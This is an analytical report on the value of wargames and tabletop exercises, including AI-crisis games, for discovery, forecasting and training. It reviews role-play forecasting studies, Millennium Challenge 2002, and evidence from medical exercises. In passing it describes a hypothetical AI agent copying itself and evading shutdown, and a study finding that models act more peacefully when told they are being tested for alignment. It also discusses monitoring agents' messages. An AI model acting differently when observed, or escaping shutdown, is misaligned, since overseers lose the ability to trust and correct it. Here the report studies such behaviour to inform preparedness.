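| National Security Institute | Wrote their own moves | Pursue Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | No nuclear threats |

The instructions may also explain why Hogan and Brennen present their hawk persona as evidence that personas matter, whereas Lamparth and colleagues found that they didn't. The hawk persona is a goal, while "aggressive sociopath" describes a temperament, and models of that period may have followed goals but ignored temperaments.

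The table can't settle the question, because the games also used different models and scenarios. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models how willing they were to start a war. Adding one sentence that told them they were being tested for alignment with human values reduced their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. An organiser who mentions that the exercise is a test could therefore get a much more peaceful game.

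League and Dawson propose three studies. The cheapest would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary whether players choose moves from a list or write their own, and whether the game gives them goals. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. With 160 runs on each side of a comparison, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points, so an effect as large as the one in their third version would be obvious. If the goals caused the escalation, earlier studies would have measured the games more than the models. If they didn't, the study still couldn't show whether training texts caused it, because a single model has only one training history.

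Their second study would look for when models stop reasoning and start repeating their training data. It would start with real historical situations and change them step by step. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Models have no history of AI catastrophes to repeat, but they could repeat fiction or a published scenario such as AI 2027, and designers might mistake this for confirmation of the scenario.

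The third study would repeat the work across many models, because running a single model a thousand times doesn't remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

### What survives the substitution?

Of the four purposes of an exercise, discovery suffers least when AI models replace human players. In the invented incident with the hospital bed agent, planners could run a thousand versions that varied who started the copies, when the company noticed and who could order a shutdown. They could then read the strangest results and choose one for human players. It wouldn't matter much that the models didn't behave like officials, because people can judge each idea on its merits. But the planners shouldn't treat the share of runs that ended badly as a probability. AI catastrophes are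 poorly understood, and Defense One (2025) carried a similar warning that AI is riskier to use on such topics than on familiar ones, where it is relatively safe because people can cross-check the results.

Models can help test a plan. A model given the hospitals' contracts might flag that each hospital can veto a shutdown, and finding this before the exercise would save ten people an afternoon. But the model couldn't check whether the duty officer answers the phone at night. Reading a transcript of simulated officials arguing would also probably persuade real officials less than arguing with one another would.

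An exercise can't train people if models take their place, but models can make practice cheaper by playing the other roles. *Backdoors & Breaches* is a tabletop game about cyberattacks, and *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser version with AI agents and an AI coach. Its designers have not yet measured what larger and more varied groups learn from it.

League and Dawson also favor including models because real decision-makers will increasingly consult them. An exercise without an AI adviser would then leave out part of the response. In a loss-of-control exercise, players could rely on the adviser for the first hour and then learn that it runs on the same model as the agents they are trying to stop.

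## How well do games predict real crises?

A game can show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is. Suppose one group playing the hospital incident notices that any hospital can veto a shutdown. A single run is enough to establish this, because anyone can then check the contracts. But if three groups in ten fail to contain the agent, a real company wouldn't necessarily fail 30% of the time, because that figure depends on who played, how the facilitator ruled and how hard the planners made the scenario.

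Claims about what is possible need checking. If a game's facilitator rules that an AI agent talks a power-station engineer into reconnecting it, the run shows only that somebody could imagine this. Specialists can then go through the story step by step and reject it if any step couldn't happen. A probability is harder to check, because someone has to make many predictions with games and compare them with what happened. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have done this for a much simpler kind of role-play.

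### Acting out real disputes

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, asked its executives to play the managers of rival generators in a newly competitive market. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. Green (2002) recounts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* that a Contact Energy manager later admitted the exercise "had already foretold the future". One such story proves little, since companies have less reason to tell researchers about role-plays that turned out to be wrong. Green therefore compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts.

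The forecasters read a description of a real conflict they were unlikely to recognise and a list of possible decisions, including the one the parties had made. Unaided judges, who had no special knowledge, picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same using their expertise. Green emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 sent back forecasts. The role-players were mostly university students. Each read about one role and then the situation, and joined a group with one person in every role. The group acted out the dispute, usually for an hour or less, and its decision counted as its forecast.

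| Conflict | Picking at random | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposing a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players and team owners dividing revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company deciding whether to buy new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
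| A drug company's board and the users of one of its drugs | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses and hospital managers arguing over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The unaided judges' predictions were hardly more accurate than chance. The role-players were more accurate than the judges in every conflict, and more accurate than the game theorists in all but one. In the steel case, most of the game theorists predicted that the company would buy no new plants. It bought two, as 10 of the 17 role-playing groups had decided.

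The figures for single conflicts are rough. Only ten groups played the football dispute, and six were right, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 26% to 88%. In the artists' dispute, only four of 14 groups chose the real decision, so an organiser who ran one role-play would probably have got the wrong answer, although most of the other groups chose something similar.

The game theorists' advantage over unaided judges disappeared in a later study. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covered eight conflicts, including five of the original ones. Game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%. Much of the game theorists' earlier lead had come from the drug company case, in which only the board was present, so there was nobody to negotiate with. For the other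 five conflicts in the 2002 study, *Role Play Works* reports accuracy of 28% for game theorists and 27% for unaided judges.

The comparison may also have been unfair to game theory. Several experts refused to take part because they thought game theory was the wrong tool for these problems, and the economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

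Role-players' accuracy seems to come mostly from interacting with each other. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked naval postgraduates and other students to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. This improved accuracy only slightly, whereas groups who role-played the same nine conflicts reached 60%. Pooling several people's judgement doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, found that neither collaboration nor expertise seemed to affect accuracy. The thesis also found that forecasters who compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, which makes this the second-best method for organisers who can't gather a group.

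These results still call for caution, because Green, Armstrong or both carried out all of the studies and reused many of the same conflicts. Some descriptions also came from case histories or a documentary, made by people who knew the outcome and may have kept details that pointed to it. But Armstrong based the football description on articles published before the negotiations began, and the role-players still got 60% right.

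### What an AI crisis lacks

When Green's students played a nurse or a manager, they could draw on ordinary experience of money, pride and stubborn colleagues. The parties stayed the same throughout, and the list of possible decisions always included the real one. Armstrong's review in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* concludes that role-play predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to a large change.

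A crisis like the one in Robot Insurgency has almost none of these advantages. New parties, such as a cloud company or a foreign army, can enter at any time. Nobody knows the AI agents' goals, and nobody could list every possible ending. Much also depends on technical facts, such as whether infected machines will shut down on command. Players may predict whether the defence secretary will give way to the secretary of state, but they can't discover how the machines will behave by talking it through. There is also no earlier crisis of this kind to check their forecasting method against.

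Some parts of an AI crisis resemble the conflicts Green studied. For example, a ministry and a developer might disagree about whether to withdraw a model that criminals are misusing. Such a dispute has two known parties and perhaps four realistic outcomes. Researchers could ask ten groups to act out a real dispute before the parties settle it, seal the results, and later score them against the actual outcome. After a dozen disputes, they would have some idea whether an accuracy of about 60% carries over to AI policy.

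### What can four runs rule out?

Organisers sometimes point out that a particular outcome never occurred in their games. How much this shows depends first on the number of games. If an outcome has probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

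If p were any higher, the outcome would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of staying away every time.

| Independent runs in which the outcome never appears | Highest plausible probability per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

RAND ran Robot Insurgency only four times, so the results can't rule out much. Even if none of the four groups had thought of asking hospitals to disconnect from the internet, for example, more than half of all groups might still think of it. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising look much more informative. In those games, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent danger, which would suggest that teams delay in at most about 7% of games.

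But the games weren't independent, because they shared designers, rules and a social circle of players. If a team's willingness to delay depended entirely on how the facilitator presented the choice, the three facilitators who compared their lessons would supply only three independent observations, and the bound would rise to 63%. If it depended entirely on the rules, there would be only one observation and the bound would be 95%. A fair figure lies between 7% and 95%, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how strongly the shared influences affected play. Counting only the 17 games with written records would give a bound of 16% even if they were all independent.

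Running more games lowers the upper bound on the probability of an outcome that never occurs in them, but it doesn't make the game more realistic. The rules of the AI 2027 exercise don't allow progress to stall for lack of electricity. A million games would therefore put a tiny upper bound on the probability of such a stall, even though it could still happen in the real world.

### Why vivid stories seem likely

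Players can leave a game with inflated probability estimates even if the organisers never publish a number. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to the economics website Econlib, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The exercise also raised the experts' estimates for events that didn't happen.

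An AI exercise could easily raise participants' estimates of a risk without giving them new evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital next year. She then works through five versions of the attack, with causes such as a stolen model, an escaped agent or a careless contractor. Each seems at least 4% likely, so her total rises to at least 20%, although she has learned nothing new about hospitals or AI.

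The total of 158% is better evidence of a mistake than Canada's survival is. A country with a 30% chance of breaking up would usually survive, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total down to 100%, turning a 40% chance into about 25%, but the proportions would stay the same, so the outcome with the most gripping story would probably still get too large a share.

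The most open-minded experts on the subject made this mistake most often. This is a problem for organisers, who want to invite knowledgeable people willing to consider strange possibilities. Officials may also be too sure of their judgements before an exercise starts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) treats overconfidence as a problem to combat, based on some 2,000 national security officials, including people from more than forty NATO allies and partners. It used survey answers rather than the officials' real analytical work, where colleagues might catch some of the errors.

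An exercise can give players good reason to raise their probability estimates. Organisers can ask for estimates before and after play, include "none of these" among the outcomes, and require the total to be 100%. If a player's estimate doubles, organisers can ask what the player learned. Discovering that any hospital can veto a shutdown is a good reason to be more worried, but spending an afternoon picturing empty wards is not.

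### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held a $250 million exercise with 13,500 personnel to test new ideas about fighting quick, decisive wars. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which most people took to represent Iraq or Iran. After his side received an ultimatum demanding surrender, he struck first. His forces fired missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships while speedboats full of explosives rammed the American fleet. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reports that 19 ships sank, including an aircraft carrier, and that Van Riper recalled the attack taking five or ten minutes.

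General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, had the ships refloated. Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise an assault and had only a 36-hour window to do it. Kernan had said before the exercise that the opposing force could win. In a September briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he explained that the opposing force's commander could think freely but that every exercise has constraints.

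The restart was reasonable. The American side learned from its defeat and fought off later attacks, and the troops got their practice. But the controllers then went much further, forbidding Van Riper's forces to fire on certain transport aircraft and ordering them to leave air defences in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command after six days.

Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes how the controllers made rulings to produce the results they needed. They counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because the Americans needed the rest to continue. Later the American force was too weak to attack four defended islands, so the controllers told the opposing side to script a surrender on two of them. The Americans also fired more missile interceptors of one type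 than the real military expected to own by then. Van Riper warned that "absolutely no conclusions should be drawn" from the apparent success of the American missile defences.

Some findings were valid despite the scripting because they didn't depend on what the enemy did. For example, Kernan reported that the American commander could direct more than 400 planners and commanders from an aircraft. But the later battles couldn't show that the new way of fighting would defeat a determined opponent, because the controllers had already ruled out an American defeat.

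In its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. Zenko points out that the same report acknowledges that scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory" (blue was the American side). Senior officials had nevertheless told reporters in 2002 that the exercise validated every major concept, though Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Outsiders had to wait to compare these accounts because the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of Van Riper's report after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

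An AI company could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose its engineers can't find the runaway copies of an agent while the communications team waits for its turn. The facilitator may sensibly announce that the engineers have found them so the exercise can continue. But the after-action report should record that the engineers failed and that everything afterwards followed from the facilitator's ruling. Otherwise, the board may read that the company contained the agent in 40 minutes.

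### Games as a source of hypotheses

*Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that teachers of wargaming use Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a game, but Zenko thinks the exercise was highly useful. The defeated American commander, General B. B. Bell, said everyone had learned from it, and he later set up at least 20 teams to challenge his own forces' plans.

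Both views can be right. The fleet sank once, so the exercise can't show how often such an attack would succeed. But it did give others a specific idea to investigate, that a fleet's defences might fail if enough cheap weapons arrived together. A naval expert began checking almost immediately. The simulation had wrongly prevented American ships from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft, so the expert removed every hit from those missiles. This saved only one of the lost ships.

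Scholars who defend wargames often do so on these grounds. On their view, a game generates hypotheses, and other methods have to test them. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1961, in a passage that Green quotes, that no straightforward analysis will map all the routes a crisis could take, whereas role-play does generate such complexities. Three observations from AI exercises show how this division of labour could work:

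| What happened in the game | Hypothesis | A test that doesn't need a game |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in the FlowGPT exercises argued about when attacks became a national crisis | Governments that agree on a threshold beforehand respond sooner | Compare response times in past cyberattacks |
| Robot Insurgency players doubted that they could shut down infected machines | The machines would ignore a command sent over the network | Infect machines on an isolated network and send the command |
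| Teams in Intelligence Rising never delayed a deployment | Companies rarely hold back a finished model because of a safety concern | Count real postponements and find out the reasons for them |

Organisers can reasonably defend a game by saying that it only generates hypotheses, but they should then list those hypotheses and name a test for each. A hypothesis can influence a minister long before anyone tests it, especially if it is presented with a memorable story and a percentage.

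Green's results suggest that role-play can produce useful forecasts as well as ideas when a few known parties have to choose among a few known options. On other questions, games may add less than their defenders claim, because a panel of experts might have thought of the same hypotheses in an hour. Researchers could test this by giving a panel and a group of players the same briefing and counting how many new ideas from each survive later tests. Green and Armstrong found that acting out a role works much better than thinking about it, which is a reason to expect the players to do better, at least on questions about how people will react to one another.

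## What do players learn, and does it last?

A game that can't predict a crisis could still be worth playing if it makes people better at handling one. Most of the evidence on whether games do this comes from emergency medicine, and little of it is strong. Of the 13 tabletop studies in the October 2026 review by Prashanth and colleagues, only two looked at how people behaved afterwards, and only one was a randomised trial.

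At most 11 of the 13 studies tested whether people learn from a tabletop. Two used a tabletop only to measure how accurately and consistently people applied rules for triage, which means sorting casualties by how urgently they need treatment. Of the rest, four tested the same people before and after, and three were quasi-experiments, in which researchers make comparisons without assigning people at random. The smallest study had 12 participants and the largest had 230.

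### The one randomised trial

*A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* (Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of teaching triage on 83 paramedic students in Bangkok. Everyone heard a 20-minute lecture. Then 41 students, chosen at random, spent 40 minutes on a tabletop exercise in groups of four. The other 42 spent ten minutes learning to use a virtual reality system and 30 minutes working alone to triage simulated casualties.

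All the students took a 20-question test before and immediately after the training. They also rated the training, including how confident it made them. A week later, each student triaged ten actors playing casualties while two specialists scored the student on three triage methods. SIEVE and START are quick first sorts, and SORT is a more detailed second check that uses measurements such as blood pressure.

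| Measure | Lecture and tabletop | Lecture and virtual reality | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before training, out of 20 | 12.5 | 12.2 | – |
| Knowledge straight after, out of 20 | 16.0 | 16.4 | – |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.74 | 0.8 |
| SIEVE accuracy a week later | 8.5 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| SORT accuracy a week later | 12.1 | 14.4 | 0.8 |
| START accuracy a week later | 10.9 | 13.1 | 0.4 |

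Each knowledge score is the total for the four parts of the test. The last column is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of students' scores, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Chance could easily explain the gaps for SIEVE and START, but probably not the one for SORT.

The tabletop group answered about 3.5 more questions correctly after training than before. The trial was designed to test virtual reality against the tabletop, the older method. It had no group that heard only the lecture and no untrained group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tabletop. We therefore can't tell from the only randomised trial in the review whether people who do a tabletop end up better prepared than people who don't, which is the most basic question about tabletops.

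It also provides little evidence about whether learning lasts. A week later, the students took a practical test for the first time instead of retaking the knowledge test. Prashanth and colleagues describe this as a test of how much knowledge the students retained, but with no earlier practical score for comparison, the results can't show whether their skills had improved, faded or stayed the same since the training.

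The SORT result favours virtual reality, but the specialists who scored the students weren't blinded to which training each student had received, and the lead researcher had helped develop the virtual reality program. The virtual reality students may also have done better because they practised alone. In a group of four, a student can let somebody else work out the answer, whereas everyone in virtual reality had to triage every casualty. If that is the reason, organisers could get some of the benefit without headsets by making each player write down a decision before the group discusses it.

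### Why scores rise anyway

Studies that test people before and after an exercise, without a comparison group, tend to overstate the exercise's benefits because scores can rise for other reasons. People do better on a test they have already seen, and the Bangkok students answered the same questions both times, in a different order. Most of what participants learned may have come from a lecture or reading pack. Over several months, they also learn from their jobs and the news.

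Another cause is regression to the mean. Suppose a ministry tests 50 duty officers on its emergency plan and sends the ten with the lowest scores to a tabletop exercise. Some of the ten don't know the plan, while others were tired or guessed badly. The tired and unlucky ones will probably score higher on a retest even if the exercise is cancelled, so the group's average will rise.

A comparison group deals with most of this, because its members also take the test twice, read the same news and have the same runs of luck. Researchers can then subtract its gain:

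effect of the exercise = (gain of those who did it) − (gain of those who didn't)

If the scores of officers who did the tabletop rise from 60% to 75%, and those of similar officers who only read the plan rise from 60% to 70%, the tabletop added five percentage points, not fifteen. The correction was large in the Bangkok trial, where the virtual reality group answered 4.2 more questions out of 20 correctly after training than before, but its gain was only 0.7 more than the tabletop group's.

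Uncontrolled tests can also understate learning when people rate themselves. A duty officer might rate her knowledge of the plan 8 out of 10 beforehand, discover during the exercise how much she had missed, and give herself a 6 at the end, even though she now knows more. So if participants leave feeling less ready, that doesn't necessarily mean the exercise failed.

Larger reviews also rely on studies with weak designs. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises of all kinds. They found that exercises improved participants' knowledge, competence and confidence straight afterwards, but it wasn't clear whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response. *Tabletop Simulations in Medical Emergencies* (Frégeau, Vinette and colleagues, 2025) covered 70 studies, 33 of which were descriptive. According to Prashanth and colleagues, those 70 studies also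 reported mainly on reactions and learning. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) included 17 studies, all observational, whose results couldn't be combined statistically.

Reviewers sometimes draw firmer conclusions than such evidence allows. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) selected 29 papers for *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* and wrote that there is "no doubt" that these exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. In the next sentence they call for more rigorous evaluation, so some doubt seems reasonable.

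Paying for a more realistic exercise doesn't solve this problem. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* that researchers had made little systematic effort to examine whether full-scale exercises develop knowledge and skills. Doing a task plausibly teaches more than talking about it, but a hospital that spends more on a live exercise can't assume that its staff will learn proportionately more.

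### Six months later

*Extending the Reach of Pediatric Emergency Preparedness* (So and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few evaluations to include follow-up questions after participants had gone home. In February 2017, 26 paediatricians and public health staff from four US states took part by video in a tabletop exercise on children's needs in a disaster. Beforehand, 10 of the 18 who answered said they could identify their state's strengths and weaknesses in this area. Afterwards, 16 of 18 said they could. Knowledge and confidence also rose for most of the tasks the organisers asked about.

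The follow-up surveys, one month and six months after the exercise, covered what people had done since. Fourteen people answered each survey. The number who reported progress in raising awareness among potential partners rose from four in the first survey to seven in the second, and so did the number who reported progress in running similar exercises.

That increase contradicts the usual expectation that the effects of training fade. Knowledge probably does fade, but projects take time to organise, so a survey after one month would have missed some of the activity. Evaluators may therefore need to ask participants what they remember at one time and what they have changed at another.

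The result is still weak evidence that the exercise caused the progress. Twelve of the 26 participants didn't answer the last survey. If none of them had made progress, the share of participants who had made progress would fall from half to about a quarter. Participants reported on their own work, and nobody surveyed similar staff who hadn't attended the exercise. Some paediatricians interested enough in disasters to attend might have contacted partners and run exercises anyway.

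Participants often don't complete follow-up assessments. The review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* includes a study of a four-hour emergency course for public health nurses in New York. Of 764 nurses, 678 took part in the first assessments, but only 230 took part in the follow-up. People who remember or have used the material are probably more willing to answer questions about it, so the follow-up results may overstate how much the whole group retained.

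Skills are harder to follow up than opinions because people have to come and demonstrate them. *Helping Mothers Survive Bleeding After Birth* describes a study of childbirth simulation training, not a tabletop exercise, that tested participants' knowledge, skills and confidence separately before the training, straight after it and nine months later. At nine months, 31 of the 38 participants took the knowledge test and completed the confidence questionnaire, but only 23 took the skills test. Separate tests are useful because they can show whether confidence has outlasted skill, but the researchers would need to check whether the eight people who missed only the skills test had done worse on the earlier tests.

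Some evidence is more encouraging. A 2023 conference abstract on C-MCIREM, a course on responding to chemical accidents, reports a "significant increase and persistence in knowledge". An earlier evaluation of the course, one of the 13 studies in the 2026 review, tested 40 people before and after a 25-minute exercise. *Application of Gamification Teaching in Disaster Education*, a review of 16 studies, describes very high knowledge retention among public health students who played a tabletop game about mass casualties. People can probably remember a clear procedure for a while after practising it, since most other training relies on this. It is much less certain how long the effects of a single session last.

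The 2026 review includes two studies of later behaviour, but neither settles whether exercises change it. One asked health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing whether earlier exercises had helped. The other followed 16 doctors in a Swedish programme on disaster medicine and found that participants went on to roles such as departmental preparedness coordinator. Doctors who choose such a programme may well have taken those jobs anyway.

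Prashanth and colleagues suspect that lasting change depends more on repetition and timing than on any one exercise. They cite general research on learning showing that the spacing of practice affects how much people retain, and one of the 13 studies they reviewed recommends an exercise every six months. But they acknowledge that their review doesn't establish how much practice is enough. An organisation could find out by giving staff a ten-minute quiz every two months and scheduling the next exercise when scores drop.

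### Feeling ready

Organisers often measure confidence because questionnaires are easy to run. After a tabletop about a respiratory pandemic, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency", according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. The organisers asked them at the end of the exercise, before anyone had corrected a plan or had time to forget what they had learned. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses*, used a scale of satisfaction and self-confidence to help evaluate a tabletop competition for 90 Chinese nurses. Studies that compare two methods sometimes rely on opinions too. *Tutorless board game as an alternative to tabletop exercise* compares Malaysian medical students' opinions of a board game and a conventional tabletop.

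Players in a tabletop can easily gain confidence without gaining competence, because they describe actions without performing them. In the invented hospital incident, the company's engineer says, "We'd cancel the agent's passwords," and the facilitator moves on to the next inject. She feels that she has dealt with a runaway agent, but she hasn't found out that the system requires a second person's approval, or that the second person is on holiday.

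Working in a group can have a similar effect. If only one of ten players, a lawyer, knows who may order a shutdown, the other nine will see the team solve the problem and may go home more confident without knowing the answer. Evaluators will miss this if they score the team's performance instead of testing each player separately.

The Bangkok trial offers some evidence that confidence only partly follows skill. The virtual reality group was much more confident than the tabletop group and more accurate at SORT, so some of its confidence was justified. But the two groups were almost equally accurate at SIEVE, and their knowledge test scores differed by less than half a question. A hospital that chose between the two methods on confidence alone would overestimate the advantage of virtual reality, which was clear only on SORT.

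Confidence still has some value. A duty officer who knows the right number to call but doubts her own judgement may wait an hour before waking a minister. Confidence in a wrong answer is dangerous, though, so an evaluator can ask players how sure they are of each answer. If a player is 90% sure on average across ten questions but gets only six right, the exercise has left her overconfident, and the evaluator can tell her so.

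### Games for the public

Most people who would live through a disaster will never attend a government tabletop exercise, but thousands can play an online game. In September 2008, the Institute for the Future, a Californian nonprofit, launched Superstruct, in which players were to imagine life in 2019 and record how they, their families and their communities might respond to a catastrophic population collapse (*SUPERSTRUCT*, 2008). Nearly 10,000 people took part over six weeks. One of the game's five threats was a fictional respiratory disease, which according to RISE, a conference organiser, began in China in the autumn of 2019.

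When COVID-19 arrived, Superstruct's 2008 scenario looked remarkably good. The game's designer, Jane McGonigal, also came to believe that playing had prepared people emotionally. Her evidence, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, is notes that players sent her, such as "I'm not freaking out, I already worked through the panic and anxiety". The interview attributes that note to a Superstruct player. But *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats* (Samuel, 2022) attributes almost the same words to a player of EVOKE, a game that McGonigal ran for the World Bank in 2010 with nearly 20,000 people. The player recalled imagining the pandemic "10 years ago", which fits EVOKE better. So the best-known evidence that Superstruct prepared people may come from a different game.

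Even if the notes came from Superstruct players, they couldn't show how many players were better prepared. Fifty notes would represent only about half of one percent of players. A player who panicked in March 2020, or who had forgotten the game, had little reason to email its designer. People who volunteer to spend weeks imagining disasters may also have been calmer and better informed than their neighbours before they started.

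McGonigal's explanation is plausible. Players write short diary entries as themselves, not as a minister or a general, describing what they would feel and do on a particular day, and some practised wearing masks in public. McGonigal compares this to exposure therapy, in which people gradually get used to something they fear, and says players find a real crisis familiar instead of shocking. But players can become calmer without becoming better prepared, for example if they still keep no spare medicine at home.

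The games seem to have been more useful for discovering problems than the emails suggest. Players told McGonigal that they would break quarantine to attend religious services, that masks got in the way of social life, and that mothers wouldn't know how to work if schools closed. All three became problems during COVID-19. But these were lessons for officials about the public, and McGonigal says that before 2020 she saw the games' main purpose as changing the players. She also doubts that governments can act on what such games reveal.

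Researchers could test whether a game changes household preparation by offering it to 200 families chosen at random from a group of 400, and giving the other 200 a leaflet with the same advice. Six months later, someone who didn't know which families had played would check for stored water, medicines and an agreed meeting place. Checking is important because people who have just played a disaster game will probably say they intend to prepare, whether or not they follow through.

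A real disaster could spoil such a study. *When reality outruns imagination* (2020) recounts how real events overtook a 2009 simulation of a near-future pandemic, the first serious game the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had funded. Once an outbreak is in the news, families who never played will start buying medicine too, so the difference between the groups may disappear even if the game worked.

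### What AI players have learned

The published accounts of the main AI exercises focus on what organisers learned from the players. Neither RAND's account of Robot Insurgency nor the 2025 study of Intelligence Rising reports testing what players knew before and after the game. The players' ratings of the Snow Globe game with AI assistants measure only their reaction to it.

Some players have described what they learned. Steven Adler's case for monitoring AI agents' messages is more useful than the emails to McGonigal because he gives reasons that others can assess. But he already knew a lot about AI safety, so his experience is weak evidence of what a minister's adviser with no background in the subject would learn.

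The medical studies are a better guide to how well exercises teach rules than to how well they teach judgement. Triage has rules, so examiners can mark a student right or wrong. Parts of an AI emergency plan are similar, such as who may order a shutdown, which agency to call and how soon a company must report an incident. Players can probably learn these facts from a tabletop and remember them for at least a few weeks, though a one-page summary and a quiz might work just as well. Deciding whether to trust an early report that China is responsible for an attack takes judgement. Evaluators have no answer key for that decision, so they could at most check whether players asked sensible questions and changed their minds when the evidence changed.

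Cabinet-level AI exercises also resemble only some of the medical ones. They bring several organisations together to work out who does what, as did the exercises in four of the 13 studies in the 2026 review. All the evidence on later behaviour and organisational results comes from those four studies, but none was randomised. The trial with the most careful measurements was very different from a cabinet exercise, because it tested individual students on a fixed procedure.

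Lessons about AI may also go out of date faster than people forget them. An ambulance worker who learned START triage five years ago can still use it. An official who played only the first turn of the FlowGPT exercise might remember that the government should press the developer to close suspicious accounts, but that advice would be out of date once criminals switched to an open-weight model. An evaluator who tested her on the original scenario a year later would miss this, because her answer would still be correct for that scenario.

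## Do people who have exercised respond better in a real emergency?

Researchers rarely get to follow people from an exercise into a real disaster, but they could after the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena in England. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a concert. The city's health services had rehearsed for a mass-casualty attack about two months earlier, and its police, fire and ambulance services had taken part in several terrorism exercises over the previous year. The plan for sending casualties to hospital worked well, but coordination at the scene broke down.

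### Elsa and Socrates

Exercise Elsa, on 22 March 2017, was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mainly health service commanders. They discussed how to care for about 400 casualties, including children and people with burns, from two simultaneous incidents. Exercise Socrates, a week later, was operations-based and ran in real time. Its scenario was a suicide bombing and a gun attack at Manchester Airport, with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff decided which hospital should take each imaginary patient, and hospital staff practised sorting patients and planning their care.

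Both exercises used a new draft plan that set in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, and with what kinds of injury. Staff became convinced through the Socrates exercise that the hospitals could manage those numbers for the first two hours.

On the night of the bombing, the health service decided to follow the draft plan. Ambulance controllers didn't have to phone hospitals to ask which could take ten patients, and hospitals knew what sort of injuries to expect. One responder told Skryabina and colleagues, for their 2020 paper on the effects of the two exercises, that nobody would have chosen to use the plan without the confidence they gained from Socrates.

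Staff also described smaller changes. One person who helped decide which patients went to surgery had learned to leave space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and did so. One hospital moved patients along a one-way route it had already tried out, and treated parents and children together. Staff had also fixed some simple faults after the exercises, so they could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

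### What 86 responders reported

Between August and December 2017, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to the Manchester bombing or to two attacks in London. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester. Thirty-six respondents had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 hadn't. The table gives some of their average ratings.

| What people rated or reported | Had exercised | Had not | Could chance explain the gap? |
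|---|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 | Probably not (p = 0.001) |
| Their own response | 4.06 | 3.94 | Yes |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | Yes |
| Communication inside their organisation | 3.86 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Communication with other organisations | 3.42 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Whether their main role was clear | 92% said yes | 90% said yes | Yes |

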